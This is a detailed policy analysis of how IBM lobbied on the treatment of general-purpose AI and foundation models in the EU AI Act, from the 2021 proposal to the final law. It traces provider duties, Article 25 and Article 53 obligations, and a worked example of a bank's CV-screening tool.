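# IBM's lobbying on general-purpose AI and foundation models in the EU AI Act

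## The 2021 proposal and IBM's first request

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then negotiated the text, and the law came into force in August 2024. One of their hardest disputes concerned general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can serve many purposes. For example, one client may use a language model to draft letters while another uses the same model to sort job applications. The legislators disagreed on whether responsibility for errors in the sorting should fall only on the firm using the model this way or also on the firm that built it.

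In a submission to the Commission in the summer of 2021, IBM argued that the law should regulate uses of AI and place most duties near the point of use. This was more than a year before the launch of ChatGPT.

### How the Commission's proposal worked

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted AI by intended use into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. It would have banned a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities. Limited-risk uses such as chatbots would have faced little more than disclosure requirements, and the Commission encouraged voluntary codes of conduct for minimal-risk uses. Nearly all of the proposal's requirements applied to high-risk uses. The Commission expected these to make up 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications, according to *Regulating Foundation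 Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the deal legislators later reached.

The proposal classed a system as high-risk if it was a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already required an outside body to check, or if its use was listed in Annex III, which included hiring and credit scoring. The second test depended on the system's "intended purpose", which the Commission defined by the seller's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Two firms could therefore sell much the same software, with one subject to the Act's heaviest requirements and the other to almost none.

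Most duties went to the "provider". This was the party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. For a high-risk system the provider had to:

- run a risk-management process over the system's whole life;
- meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness;
- complete a conformity assessment, a check against those requirements that the provider of an Annex III system could usually carry out itself;
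- register the system in an EU database, monitor it after release and report serious incidents.

The "user", which the final law calls the "deployer", was the organisation running the system in its professional work. It had far fewer duties than the provider. It had to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance and keep records.

The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose AI. It mentioned firms that make models for others to build on in Recital 60, where the Commission wrote that suppliers of software, tools, components, pre-trained models and data should cooperate, "as appropriate", with the providers and users of AI systems. Recitals, the numbered explanations at the head of an EU law, guide its interpretation but do not create duties by themselves. The Commission assumed that whoever built a high-risk system would obtain the necessary information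 from its suppliers. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, it mostly had narrow models in mind, such as those that classify images or text.

### IBM's business and "precision regulation"

The gap mattered to IBM because, as it told the Commission in its submission, many of its products were general-purpose tools and APIs, the interfaces that let a client's software use a vendor's. Customers in many industries used them to develop and train AI systems with their own data. IBM often could not know whether a customer would build a stock-control program or a system for rejecting loan applicants. If the law made IBM the provider of the customer's system, IBM would be responsible for a conformity assessment of something it had neither designed nor seen, whereas it would have to cooperate only to some extent if the customer were the provider.

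IBM called its preferred approach "precision regulation" before the Commission had drafted the Act. In the essay *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc of IBM's Policy Lab called for duties that grow with the harm a particular application could do. IBM elsewhere dates the essay to 21 January 2020, a month before the Commission's White Paper on AI. Hagemann and Leclerc wanted companies to appoint a lead official for AI ethics, assess the risk of each use, disclose the purpose of a system, explain its decisions and test it for bias. They also suggested splitting responsibility between "providers", which contribute research, tools and APIs early on, and "owners", which later train, operate or own the model in commercial use.

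IBM's essay and the Commission's text use "provider" to mean different things. IBM uses it for a toolmaker. In the Commission's text, the provider is the firm responsible for the finished system, which is often the firm IBM called the "owner".

Hagemann and Leclerc still gave toolmakers some responsibility. They expected both providers and owners to make a first assessment of potential harm, and wrote that all organisations involved in developing AI share some responsibility for testing it before and after sale. They preferred to secure this testing through standards and best practice, without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements".

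The Commission's proposal looked much like precision regulation, and IBM had contributed to the expert group on AI ethics whose recommendations the Commission drew on. This is weak evidence that IBM shaped the proposal, because EU product-safety law already worked in a similar way, with the manufacturer in the role the Act gives to the provider of an AI system.

### The submission of August 2021

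The Commission took comments on its proposal until 6 August 2021 and received 304, according to the legal news site JD Supra. IBM's submission is undated. *AI Regulation in the US & EU* (Greytok, Flamant and colleagues, 2021), slides for a panel that September, lists it as "August, 2021" and links to an entry on the Commission's consultation site. The August date is probably right, since two of the four panellists worked for IBM. A copy on the Privacy Security Academy's website is in a folder dated July 2021, which would fit with IBM finishing the text shortly before filing it.

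IBM broadly supported the proposal. It endorsed the bans and the disclosure rule for chatbots, and it welcomed the risk-based approach, which it took to mean a law that would "regulate high-risk use cases, not the AI technology itself". Its objections to the rest of the high-risk regime were mostly practical. It thought a requirement for data to be "free of errors" was impossible to meet, and asked for wording that referred to industry standards. It wanted more than 24 months before the law applied. It also asked the Commission to delete the power of market surveillance authorities to request source code, arguing that disclosure would endanger trade secrets and that the authorities did not need the code.

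IBM's complaint about employment is less persuasive. It objected to classifying "all HR applications" as high-risk and asked the Commission to separate them by use, but Annex III already named particular uses. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* (2021) quotes a passage from it covering systems for recruitment or selection, including "screening or filtering applications". The commentary supports high-risk status for AI at work but considers the proposal far too weak to protect workers. IBM did not name the HR uses it would take off the list, so its position on CV screening is unclear.

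### Taking the toolbox out of the definition

IBM's larger requests concerned its own position under the proposal, and the first was about the definition of an "AI system". The Commission had defined this as software that uses certain listed techniques and can, "for a given set of human-defined objectives", generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

IBM thought this definition was too broad. It gave the example of Watson Studio, its workspace for data scientists, which combines collaboration features with open-source tools and helps clients deploy models and manage their robustness and fairness. A product like this produces outputs and could be said to have the objective of helping people build AI systems, but IBM argued that such an objective should not count. It asked the Commission to state that the definition excludes general-purpose "building block" or "development"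 tools, which serve as components or precursors of AI systems.

It also proposed to replace "human-defined objectives" with "intended purpose", and to cover only software whose outputs its developer cannot fully predict. IBM presented the second change as a way to exclude ordinary programs such as satellite navigation. The "intended purpose" wording alone would have had much of the carve-out's effect, because software that its maker sells for no particular purpose has no specific intended purpose and, on a strict reading, would not be an AI system.

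IBM based its argument on a data-science workspace, but its wording on components and precursors was broad enough to cover pre-trained models, which are a different kind of "building block". There is a reasonable case for treating a workspace differently from what clients build with it, since it leaves most choices to them. But a pre-trained model already reflects its maker's choices, above all the choice of training data, and these carry over into whatever the client builds.

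### Article 28

The second request dealt with the handover of responsibility from one firm to another. Under Article 28(1) of the proposal, a user or other third party took on the duties of a provider in three cases:

- (a) it placed a high-risk system on the market, or put one into service, under its own name or trademark;
- (b) it changed the intended purpose of a high-risk system that was already on the market or in service;
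- (c) it made a substantial modification to a high-risk system.

IBM read this together with Recital 60 and concluded that the Commission already intended, as IBM wanted, for the client that turns a general-purpose tool into a high-risk system to bear the high-risk duties, with help from the toolmaker. By its own account, IBM asked only for the text to be "more explicit".

That description is fair for Article 28(1)(a). IBM wanted to add that a firm also becomes the provider if it turns an existing system into a high-risk one, by training it or changing it in some other way. In the Commission's draft, cases (b) and (c) covered only systems that were already high-risk. A client that trained a harmless general product for a high-risk job, without putting its own name on the result, therefore fitted none of the three cases neatly. IBM's wording would have closed this gap and made sure that somebody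 was responsible.

The proposed Article 28(3) went further. IBM took the list of suppliers from Recital 60 almost word for word, including those who supply pre-trained models and data. Under the recital, these suppliers "should cooperate", but under IBM's article they "should not be considered providers for the purposes of this Regulation". The exemption would therefore have been in the binding part of the law, while the cooperation meant to balance it remained in a recital. IBM accepted that toolmakers need to cooperate but proposed no article requiring it.

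A blanket exemption is also hard to reconcile with another passage of the same submission. IBM urged the Commission to respect how fluid roles in the AI market are, and observed that either "the original developer or a later user" might be the right party to test a system for bias and accuracy, depending on how the system responds to new training data. If the original developer is sometimes the right party, a rule that original developers of pre-trained models are never providers will sometimes make the wrong party responsible.

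### A bank and a CV-screening tool

Suppose a bank wants software to rank job applications. It licenses a pre-trained language model from a vendor, trains it further on the bank's past applications and hiring decisions, and has its recruiters use the result. The tool screens applications, so it is high-risk under Annex III. The vendor sells the model for general work with text and does not know about the project.

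Under the Commission's text, the bank is the provider because it developed the system and put it into service under its own name. Putting a system into service included doing so for one's own use. The bank is also the user, so it has the full set of high-risk duties, although it could include the risk-management part in procedures that EU banking law already required. The vendor should cooperate as appropriate. IBM's amendments would not have changed who is responsible in this basic case, but they would have had an effect if the facts were slightly different.

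| Situation | Commission's 2021 text | With IBM's amendments |
|---|---|---|
| The bank trains the model and runs the tool under its own name | The bank is the provider | The bank is the provider |
| The bank trains a vendor's general product for screening but keeps the vendor's brand on it | Unclear, because none of the three cases in Article 28(1) plainly applies | The bank is the provider |
| The vendor supplies a general model and nothing more | The vendor is not the provider of the screening tool, and a recital asks it to cooperate | An article excludes the vendor from the role of provider, and the recital stays as it was |
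| The vendor advertises its model for screening job applicants | The vendor is probably a provider too, because sales material helps to fix the intended purpose | Arguable, because the vendor could invoke the exemption for suppliers of pre-trained models |

The last row depends on the words "third parties" in IBM's draft of Article 28(3). A firm that markets a hiring product in its own name is hardly a third party to it, and a court might well have said so. IBM gave no sign that it wanted to protect such a vendor. But the draft made no exception for suppliers that promote a high-risk use, and such a vendor would certainly have argued that the article protected it.

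Neither version solves the bank's problem. As the provider, the bank has to show that its training data are relevant and representative. It can do this for its own hiring records but not for the text on which the vendor trained the original model. If the model learned from that text to rate some groups of applicants lower, the bank may discover this only by testing the finished tool. The vendor knows more about the model but has fewer obligations. IBM's side argues correctly that the vendor cannot assess the risk of a hiring tool it does not know exists, but this does not explain why the vendor should not have to describe its model to a client who asks. Under the 2021 proposal, the bank would have had to bargain for that description. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that the final law requires a written agreement between the provider of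 a high-risk system and its suppliers, including those that supply models.

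## The negotiations of 2022 and 2023

In the second half of 2021 the Council briefly had a draft close to what IBM wanted. Slovenia, which drafted the Council's texts while it held the rotating presidency, added an Article 52a on general-purpose AI. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, explain that this article left general-purpose AI as such outside the Act. Duties would apply only when somebody sold or used it for a specific application that the Act covered.

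The drafts of 2022 and 2023 all put some duties on model makers. They differed mainly in whether those duties were triggered by a possible high-risk use, the making of the model itself, or the model's power.

### The Council's texts of 2022

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and in May presented its own text, which would have applied certain obligations to general-purpose AI that "may" serve as a high-risk system or as part of one. In the example of the bank's CV-screening tool, the model's vendor would have had duties of its own even if it did not know about the project, because a customer could use the model for hiring. IBM's 2021 amendments would have left those duties with the bank.

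The Council adopted its position under the Czech presidency on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kohn and van Neerven write that the Czechs proposed to apply all the high-risk obligations to general-purpose AI systems, but the adopted text was milder. According to the Council's press release, *Council of EU* (2022), only "certain requirements" would apply, and they would not apply directly. A later implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation, would specify how they applied, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment.

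### Parliament's Article 28b

Parliament settled its position in June 2023 and brought the term "foundation model" into the text, for a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Its Article 28b would have placed obligations on the makers of all such models, whatever the risk category of the eventual use. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from a Brussels economics think tank, describes the main ones. A model maker would have had to:

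- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks, with the help of independent experts;
- test the model for performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity;
- give downstream firms substantial documentation and intelligible instructions.

These duties would also have applied to a vendor whose clients used its model only to summarise meeting notes. This draft was further from IBM's position than any other.

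### The tiered plan and the November revolt

At a trilogue on 24 October 2023, the negotiators moved towards a tiered plan, and Parliament gave up its idea of uniform rules for every foundation model. Spain, which now held the Council presidency, put the plan into a draft on 5 November. All providers of foundation models would have to document what their models could and could not do and show that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in an EU database, assess systemic risks and meet auditing obligations. A provider that licensed a general-purpose system to a firm that used it for a risky purpose would have to name possible high-risk uses and give the firm the information it needed to comply.

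The institutions still disagreed about which models counted as the most powerful. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the law coming into force, while Parliament wanted them in the Act itself.

At a meeting of a Council working group on 9 November, Germany, France and Italy now opposed binding rules for foundation models and preferred self-regulation through a code of conduct. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise that kept the plan's tiers, replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", required documentation through "model cards", and at first measured systemic risk by computing power. Non-binding codes of practice would help providers comply. The three institutions discussed this text on 21 November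 without agreeing, and the next trilogue was due on 6 December.

The opponents' reasoning resembled IBM's. They argued that tiers for models were a "regulation within regulation" that endangered the Act's risk-based approach. Kohn and van Neerven attribute the change of course to pressure from national AI companies, in particular Aleph Alpha of Germany and Mistral of France, which feared falling further behind American and Chinese competitors. IBM is an American company, and the similarity of the arguments is no evidence that it was involved in the revolt.

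### IBM's white paper

Little is on the public record about what IBM told EU negotiators during these two years. LobbyFacts' *IBM Corporation (IBM)*, a page based on the EU's lobby register, covers the company only up to 19 September 2021, before the French presidency began. IBM addressed its main 2023 statements to policymakers in general or to the US Congress, so comparing them with a particular EU draft requires some inference.

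The most relevant document is *A Policymaker's Guide to Foundation Models*, a white paper from the IBM Policy Lab. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Francesca Rossi, its global leader for AI ethics, and Joshua New, a senior fellow at the Policy Lab, wrote it. IBM's summary of the paper, *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, is undated but describes a partnership with the drug company Moderna as recent. An IBM researcher also described the partnership as recent in SwissCognitive's *AI is getting smarter with foundation models* (2023), published on 3 June, so the white paper probably appeared around the time that Parliament was finishing Article 28b.

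Its central claim was that any framework for AI should be "risk-based and appropriately focused on the deployers of AI systems". IBM then asked policymakers for four things.

**Promote transparency.** In an April 2023 position paper, IBM defined transparency as making the purpose of an AI system clear to consumers and businesses. Companies would not have to reveal source code or trade secrets, and low-risk applications might need less disclosure. This definition mainly concerns the application. Parliament's documentation duty concerned the model and would have helped the bank more, because the bank already knows what its screening tool is for.

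IBM's recommendation to "leverage flexible approaches" fits its earlier preference for standards and best practice over new statutory requirements. It is also compatible with the code of conduct that the three governments wanted in November, although IBM made the recommendation months before they intervened.

**Differentiate between different kinds of business models.** Montgomery suggested why this mattered to IBM in TheStreet's *IBM exec explains the difference between it and prominent AI competitors*: "We're really focused on business applications, enterprise uses of AI". A law stricter on consumer chatbots than on models for corporate clients would have suited the company. There is also an argument for the distinction apart from IBM's interest, because corporate clients can negotiate terms and test products in ways that consumers cannot.

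IBM accepted that foundation models could amplify known risks and create new ones, and gave the example of "hallucination", the generation of plausible but false content. IBM's *Expanding on ethical considerations of foundation models* likewise divides risks into traditional, amplified and new. IBM wanted policymakers to study the new risks carefully while keeping the law technology-neutral. Parliament wanted to legally require model makers to look for such risks.

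By "deployers", IBM probably meant downstream organizations in general, including firms that turn a model into a product for a particular use. In the final Act's sense of the word, a focus on deployers would shift duties from the firm that builds a hiring tool to the employer that uses it, which IBM had not asked for in 2021.

IBM accepted that model makers should bear some responsibility. Testifying to the US Senate on 16 May 2023, Montgomery (2023) asked for the strictest rules on the riskiest uses and contrasted a chatbot that recommends restaurants with a system that supports decisions on credit or housing. That autumn IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, called in Washington for the creators of AI to be accountable too, a position he said probably did not make him "very popular amongst everybody". According to the news report *IBM CEO*, Krishna saw IBM's legal exposure as limited,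 partly because it mostly builds models for other companies. Such accountability differs from the requirements of Article 28b, because a firm can be liable for harm without having to test and document every model before release.

### Open models and the AI Alliance

IBM also opposed rules on models because of their effect on open models, which developers publish for others to run and modify. The Washington think tank Brookings had already raised this concern in August 2022, arguing that the Council's plans would create legal liability for open-source general-purpose AI and so undermine its development (Brookings 2022).

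IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including CERN, Hugging Face, Intel, Oracle and several universities. Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems* dates the launch to 29 November, but Lazzaro (2023), in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate*, reported it on 5 December, the day before the scheduled trilogue. In an IBM policy post also published on 5 December, New recommended that policymakers regulate the application of AI "regardless of whether it is open or closed" and reject a licensing regime, arguing that rules on the technology itself would limit competition, the spread of skills and even security.

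The Alliance had a policy purpose from the start. Its stated objectives included material to inform the public about "precision regulation", IBM's term, and according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2023), it would promote open innovation to policy and regulatory bodies. But it launched too late to influence the drafts of 2022 and 2023, and its launch material was not specifically about the EU. Futurum Group noted that the largest cloud companies and Nvidia were absent, so the Alliance did not represent the whole industry.

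### What the trade associations asked for

Trade associations addressed the EU drafts more directly than IBM's white paper did. BSA, which represents business software makers, led a joint statement in September 2022 (BSA, 2022). A second followed a year later; its text is in BVDW's *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023). The third, BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), came during the November dispute.

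| Date | Signatories | Main requests on general-purpose AI | Signatories with a documented IBM membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2022 | Ten associations, led by BSA | Keep general-purpose AI out of the Act | BSA |
| 29 September 2023 | Fifteen associations, led by CCIA, a computer and communications industry group | Cover these models only if used for high-risk applications; let developers forbid high-risk uses or limit their liability for what third parties do | BSA, eco |
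| 27 November 2023 | BSA, CCIA, Developers Alliance, DOT Europe, eco and ITI | Avoid "highly capable" and "high impact" categories without a clear link to risk; create a formal mechanism for model providers to share information with deployers | BSA, eco |

There is good evidence that IBM was a member of BSA. BSA (2022) included IBM in a member list attached to a letter of 25 April 2022, and BSA's *Tech-à-Tech Featuring IBM’s Jean-Marc Leclerc* (2024) still presented it as a member in December 2024. The evidence for membership of eco, a German internet industry association, is slightly weaker. The Bundestag lobby register's *IBM Deutschland GmbH* (2024) lists IBM's German subsidiary as a member on 1 February 2024, two months after the last statement, but gives no joining date.

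IBM's links to the other signatories are less clear. Its German subsidiary belonged to the American Chamber of Commerce in Germany, but a different body, AmCham EU, signed in September 2023. LobbyFacts' *ITI* shows that ITI, a technology industry council, declared no member organisations in the EU register.

BSA's wording is not IBM's own, because the April 2022 list of members also includes Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce and SAP, and a joint statement had to satisfy other associations as well. As a member, IBM probably found BSA's general position acceptable, but its membership does not show whether it proposed, supported or merely tolerated a given sentence.

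In 2022 the associations wanted general-purpose AI excluded from the Act's scope, but by November 2023 they were asking for a formal channel for providers to describe their models' capabilities and limitations. This request amounts to accepting a limited duty for upstream providers. IBM's 2021 amendments had left such cooperation in a recital. The associations still opposed extra copyright requirements, and DigitalEurope (2023), another industry group, backed the member states that wanted to limit foundation-model rules to transparency.

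### Who should carry the duties?

The case for focusing on deployers is that harm depends on how a model is used, that the deployer knows that use, and that duties on model makers burden harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

Harm depends largely on use. The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* compares summarising a restaurant menu with summarising a patient's symptoms. The task is technically the same, but a mistake in the second case could be dangerous. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) likewise starts from the point that not every risk of a foundation model matters for every use. It proposes working out which risks matter for a given use before testing a candidate model for them.

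The objection is that some flaws arise in training, before anyone has chosen a use. For example, Bruegel says OpenAI knew that GPT-4's training data had language biases, because more than 60 per cent of websites are in English. IBM's Alessandro Curioni, quoted in AI Magazine (2024), made much the same point, warning that with a big model "everything bad is transferred to other small models" that a company creates from it. TechRadar's *Defining fairness*, an article on IBM's approach to AI governance, adds that biases can resurface even after a developer removes the data behind them.

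Training determines whether a model has a flaw such as a bias towards English, and the model maker controls the training. IBM's side can rightly reply that this bias does little damage in a tool that sorts English error messages, but that only shows that the seriousness of a flaw depends on the use.

The second premise, that the deployer knows the use, is the most convincing part of IBM's case, since the vendor may not know about the bank's hiring tool. But a bank that uses the model through an API can only test its outputs, and cannot examine the training data or repair the model. The Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU Can Take on General Purpose AI* concludes that obligations should fall on whoever is best placed to meet them, including the original developers and those who adapt a model for high-risk uses.

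One option is to let companies allocate responsibilities by contract. A coalition of industry groups asked for this "contractual freedom" in Insurance Europe's *Joint industry statement on the EU AI Act*. A large bank might well obtain test results, a promise to fix defects and compensation if the model fails, but a recruitment start-up would probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms. If those terms also limited the vendor's liability for what third parties do, as the September 2023 statement proposed, the start-up would carry most of the risk and have little means of reducing it. Contracts are also of little use for open models, since a developer may not know who has downloaded one, though downstream firms have more scope to examine and modify an open model.

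Requiring vendors to share information about their models is a better answer. The Spanish draft contained such a duty, and three weeks later the associations asked for another. With a proper description of the model, the bank can direct its tests at known weaknesses or choose another supplier. It still cannot repair the model, and disclosure is of little use if the vendor has never looked for weaknesses. That is the main reason to require vendors to do some testing as well.

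The third premise concerns the burden the Act would place on developers. CCIA's *AI Foundation Models Explained* (2023) complained that Parliament's duties would apply regardless of how the models were used. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned that the Act might treat upstream open-source projects like commercial products, harming individual developers and non-profit researchers. Bruegel supported duties on model makers but thought that applying all of them in full to small providers would strengthen the leading firms.

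These costs are real, but exempting model makers moves much of the work to firms downstream, many of them small, which may each have to look for the same flaw. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that thorough bias testing costs a model maker €500,000, and that without it every firm with a high-risk application must spend €20,000 looking for the same problems. Upstream testing is then cheaper once a model has more than 25 high-risk applications. The Commission estimates that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications in general are high-risk. At that rate, downstream firms would spend €1 million to €3 million if a model had 1,000 applications. If it had only 100, they would spend €100,000 to €300,000, and upstream testing would cost more than it saved. The real saving would be smaller, since each firm would still have to test its own finished product.

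The argument for tiers depends on how widely firms use a model. Bruegel suggested full obligations for "systemic" foundation models and lighter testing for the rest. Regulators could identify the systemic ones at first by training data, computing resources and investment, and later by downloads, use in other services or revenue. In November 2023, the associations reasonably objected to categories with no clear link to risk. The computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to whether a particular hiring tool is fair. It is more defensible as an early guess at how many products will inherit the model's faults, though actual use would be a better measure once the model is on the market. A small model can still end up in a high-risk product, so Bruegel wanted every provider to do at least some risk identification, testing and documentation.

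## The final law and IBM's response, 2024 to 2026

Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a deal in December 2023, and Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024. Despite the November revolt, the law kept binding duties for makers of all general-purpose models, with heavier duties for those making the most powerful ones. IBM got most of what it wanted on how responsibility passes from one firm to another, but it did not get an exemption for firms that supply models.

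### Who becomes the provider

Article 25 took the place of Article 28 in the Commission's proposal. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text with amendments up to July 2026, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service (a contract may allocate the obligations differently);
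- substantially modifies a high-risk system in a way that leaves it high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that it becomes high-risk.

In 2021, IBM had asked for something very close to the last case. That case applies whatever brand the product carries, so it covers a client that puts a harmless general product to a high-risk use. The firm that first sold the product then stops being the provider of that system.

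That firm must still help the new provider. IBM's amendments would have left cooperation in a recital, but the final law makes it a binding duty. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the EU adopted in 2026, this help includes, where relevant, adequate technical documentation, warnings about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The trade associations had asked in September 2023 for developers to be able to forbid high-risk uses, and this exception gives them much of what they wanted. A vendor can invoke it by adding one sentence to its standard terms. A client that ignores that sentence still becomes the provider but is not entitled to the vendor's help.

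Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI model, tool, service or component for it to agree in writing on the necessary information, technical access and other assistance. IBM's draft would have exempted much the same group of suppliers. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list. Before that, the paragraph covered models only by implication, because its exception for open-source suppliers did not cover general-purpose models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may also publish template contract terms. These could help a start-up that would otherwise have to accept a large vendor's terms, but they are voluntary.

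### Duties for every general-purpose model

Article 53 departs furthest from IBM's position, because its duties apply regardless of how the model is used. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the first two. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing and the results of its evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request. It must also make information available to firms that intend to build the model into their own systems. Article 53 also requires the provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

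The European Commission's *General FAQ* justifies these rules on the grounds that downstream firms have to understand a model before they can integrate it and meet their own obligations. The rules resolve the 2023 dispute by requiring model makers to share information. They demand much less than Parliament's Article 28b, which would have made every model maker look for foreseeable risks and reduce them. Under Article 53, the maker of an ordinary model has to document its tests but has wide discretion over what to test for.

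Providers of open models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model presents systemic risk, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The law firm Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI models* (2024) explains that the exemption applies only if the licence allows others to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer publishes the weights along with information on architecture and usage.

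The exemption matters to IBM because of Granite, its family of models. *What is the Artificial Intelligence Act of the European Union* (Kosinski, Scapicchio and Robertson, 2024), an explainer on IBM's website, gives Granite as an example of a general-purpose model under the Act. IBM releases Granite models under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence, according to *EU AI Act* (Jochen Friedrich, 2025), slides by an IBM executive who works on technical standards. Those models probably qualify for the exemption, which would leave IBM with only the two duties on training data under Article 53.

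Article 25(4) is poorly suited to open models. It exempts suppliers of open-source tools from the written agreement, but not suppliers of open general-purpose models. Read literally, it would require IBM to have an agreement with every firm that puts a downloaded copy of Granite into a hiring tool, including firms IBM has never heard of. That seems unworkable unless those firms contact IBM.

### Systemic risk

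Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to present systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as presenting systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. Examples of systemic risks in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include cyberattacks, manipulation of people, AI that escapes human control, incidents involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and violations of fundamental rights.

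IBM's models were probably well below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, at least in 2025. The largest Granite model in Friedrich's slides has 34 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model of that size would reach the threshold only after about 49 trillion tokens (10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 34 billion)), which is a very large amount of text for such a small model. The upper tier mostly affects companies that build much larger models, so IBM had less reason to fear it than those companies did.

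### IBM's requests and the outcome

| IBM's request | Final text | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate uses of AI and not the technology | The high-risk rules depend on use, but Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model | Partly |
| Make the client that turns a general product into a high-risk system its provider | Article 25(1)(c) does this | Yes |
| Exempt suppliers of pre-trained models from the role of provider | They are not automatically providers of the client's system, but they have duties of their own as providers of models | Partly |
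| Exclude development tools from the definition of an AI system | The definition contains no such exclusion | No |
| Treat models for business clients differently from consumer products | Article 53 makes no such distinction | No |
| Reject a licensing regime for models | Developers need no licence to release a model | Yes |
| Allow more than 24 months before the law applies | General-purpose duties applied after 12 months; the Omnibus moved most high-risk duties to December 2027 or later | No for models, yes for most high-risk systems |

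IBM did not necessarily cause these matches. Article 28 of the proposal had an obvious gap that a careful reader in any ministry could have found. The EU drafts did not include licensing, so its absence from the final law was not a concession to IBM. Three governments and several trade associations also pressed for lighter rules on models. IBM did not get its broadest request, the exemption for model suppliers.

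### The bank's CV-screening tool under the final law

The bank is still the provider of its screening tool, but it is unlikely to become the provider of a general-purpose model by training the vendor's model further on its own hiring records. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that firms that modify a model take on the duties of a general-purpose model provider only in exceptional cases.

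The vendor now has duties even if it never hears of the project. Unless the open-source exemption applies, it must have information ready for firms that build on its model. Article 25(4) also requires it to agree with the bank on further assistance. The bank is better off than under the 2021 proposal, when it would have had to bargain for a description of the model. But it still has no general right to make the vendor test for bias against particular groups of applicants, and would have to negotiate for that.

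If the vendor instead sells a finished general-purpose system, such as an office assistant, and the bank repurposes it to rank applicants, the bank becomes the provider even if it keeps the vendor's brand. If the vendor advertises the assistant for screening applicants, the vendor is the provider and cannot claim the exemption that IBM had drafted for "third parties".

The timetable reverses the order IBM preferred. A vendor that releases a new model has had duties since 2 August 2025, but the bank's high-risk duties will not begin until 2 December 2027, the date Kosinski and colleagues give for hiring systems after the Omnibus. For those 28 months, the Act regulates the maker of the model but does not apply its high-risk requirements to the firm that uses it to rank people.

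### IBM's statements on the law

IBM welcomed the Act in general terms. In a release on the day of Parliament's vote, IBM (2024) applauded the decision, and Christina Montgomery praised the Act's risk-based approach and offered clients watsonx.governance, IBM's software for managing AI risks and compliance. The release does not mention general-purpose models, although the Act imposed the kind of duties on model makers that IBM had argued against. Soon afterwards Ana Paula Assis, who runs IBM's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, called the Act "a breakthrough in regulating this fast-evolving field" in IBM's *AI will change the world*.

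IBM had a commercial reason to be positive about the Act, since every client with duties under it might buy IBM's compliance software, watsonx.governance. That does not explain IBM's earlier position, because it released the software in 2023, two years after it had asked the Commission to place most duties on its clients.

Montgomery and Jean-Marc Leclerc gave clients more practical advice in IBM's *The EU AI Act Is About to Hit the Books* in May 2024. They told companies to list their AI applications, assess the risk of each and follow the technical standards that European bodies were writing. They noted that "generative AI is not classified as high risk", although it had to meet certain requirements. This is true of generative AI as a category but could mislead a client, because a bank that uses a generative model to screen CVs has a high-risk system, just as it would with any other kind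 of AI. Montgomery and Leclerc also told readers to expect a code on general-purpose AI and rules on publishing information about training data.

By September 2024, IBM was asking the EU to make the Act work before adding more regulation. In *Open, Collaborative, Competitive* (2024), its policy agenda for the new Commission, IBM asked for companies such as itself to be "closely associated" with the drafting of codes and guidelines. It also returned to the 2023 white paper's distinction between business models, arguing that policymakers should treat business and consumer markets differently because firms that serve other businesses work under well-functioning contracts and do not have unfettered access to client data.

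The point about client data is fair for privacy rules, but it has little to do with what a model learned before the client used it. The people a business system affects are often not party to its contracts. A job applicant at a bank has no agreement with the bank's vendor and has probably never heard of it. The Act did not adopt IBM's distinction for models. Annex XIII, which lists criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk, even counts registered business users as a sign of the model's reach.

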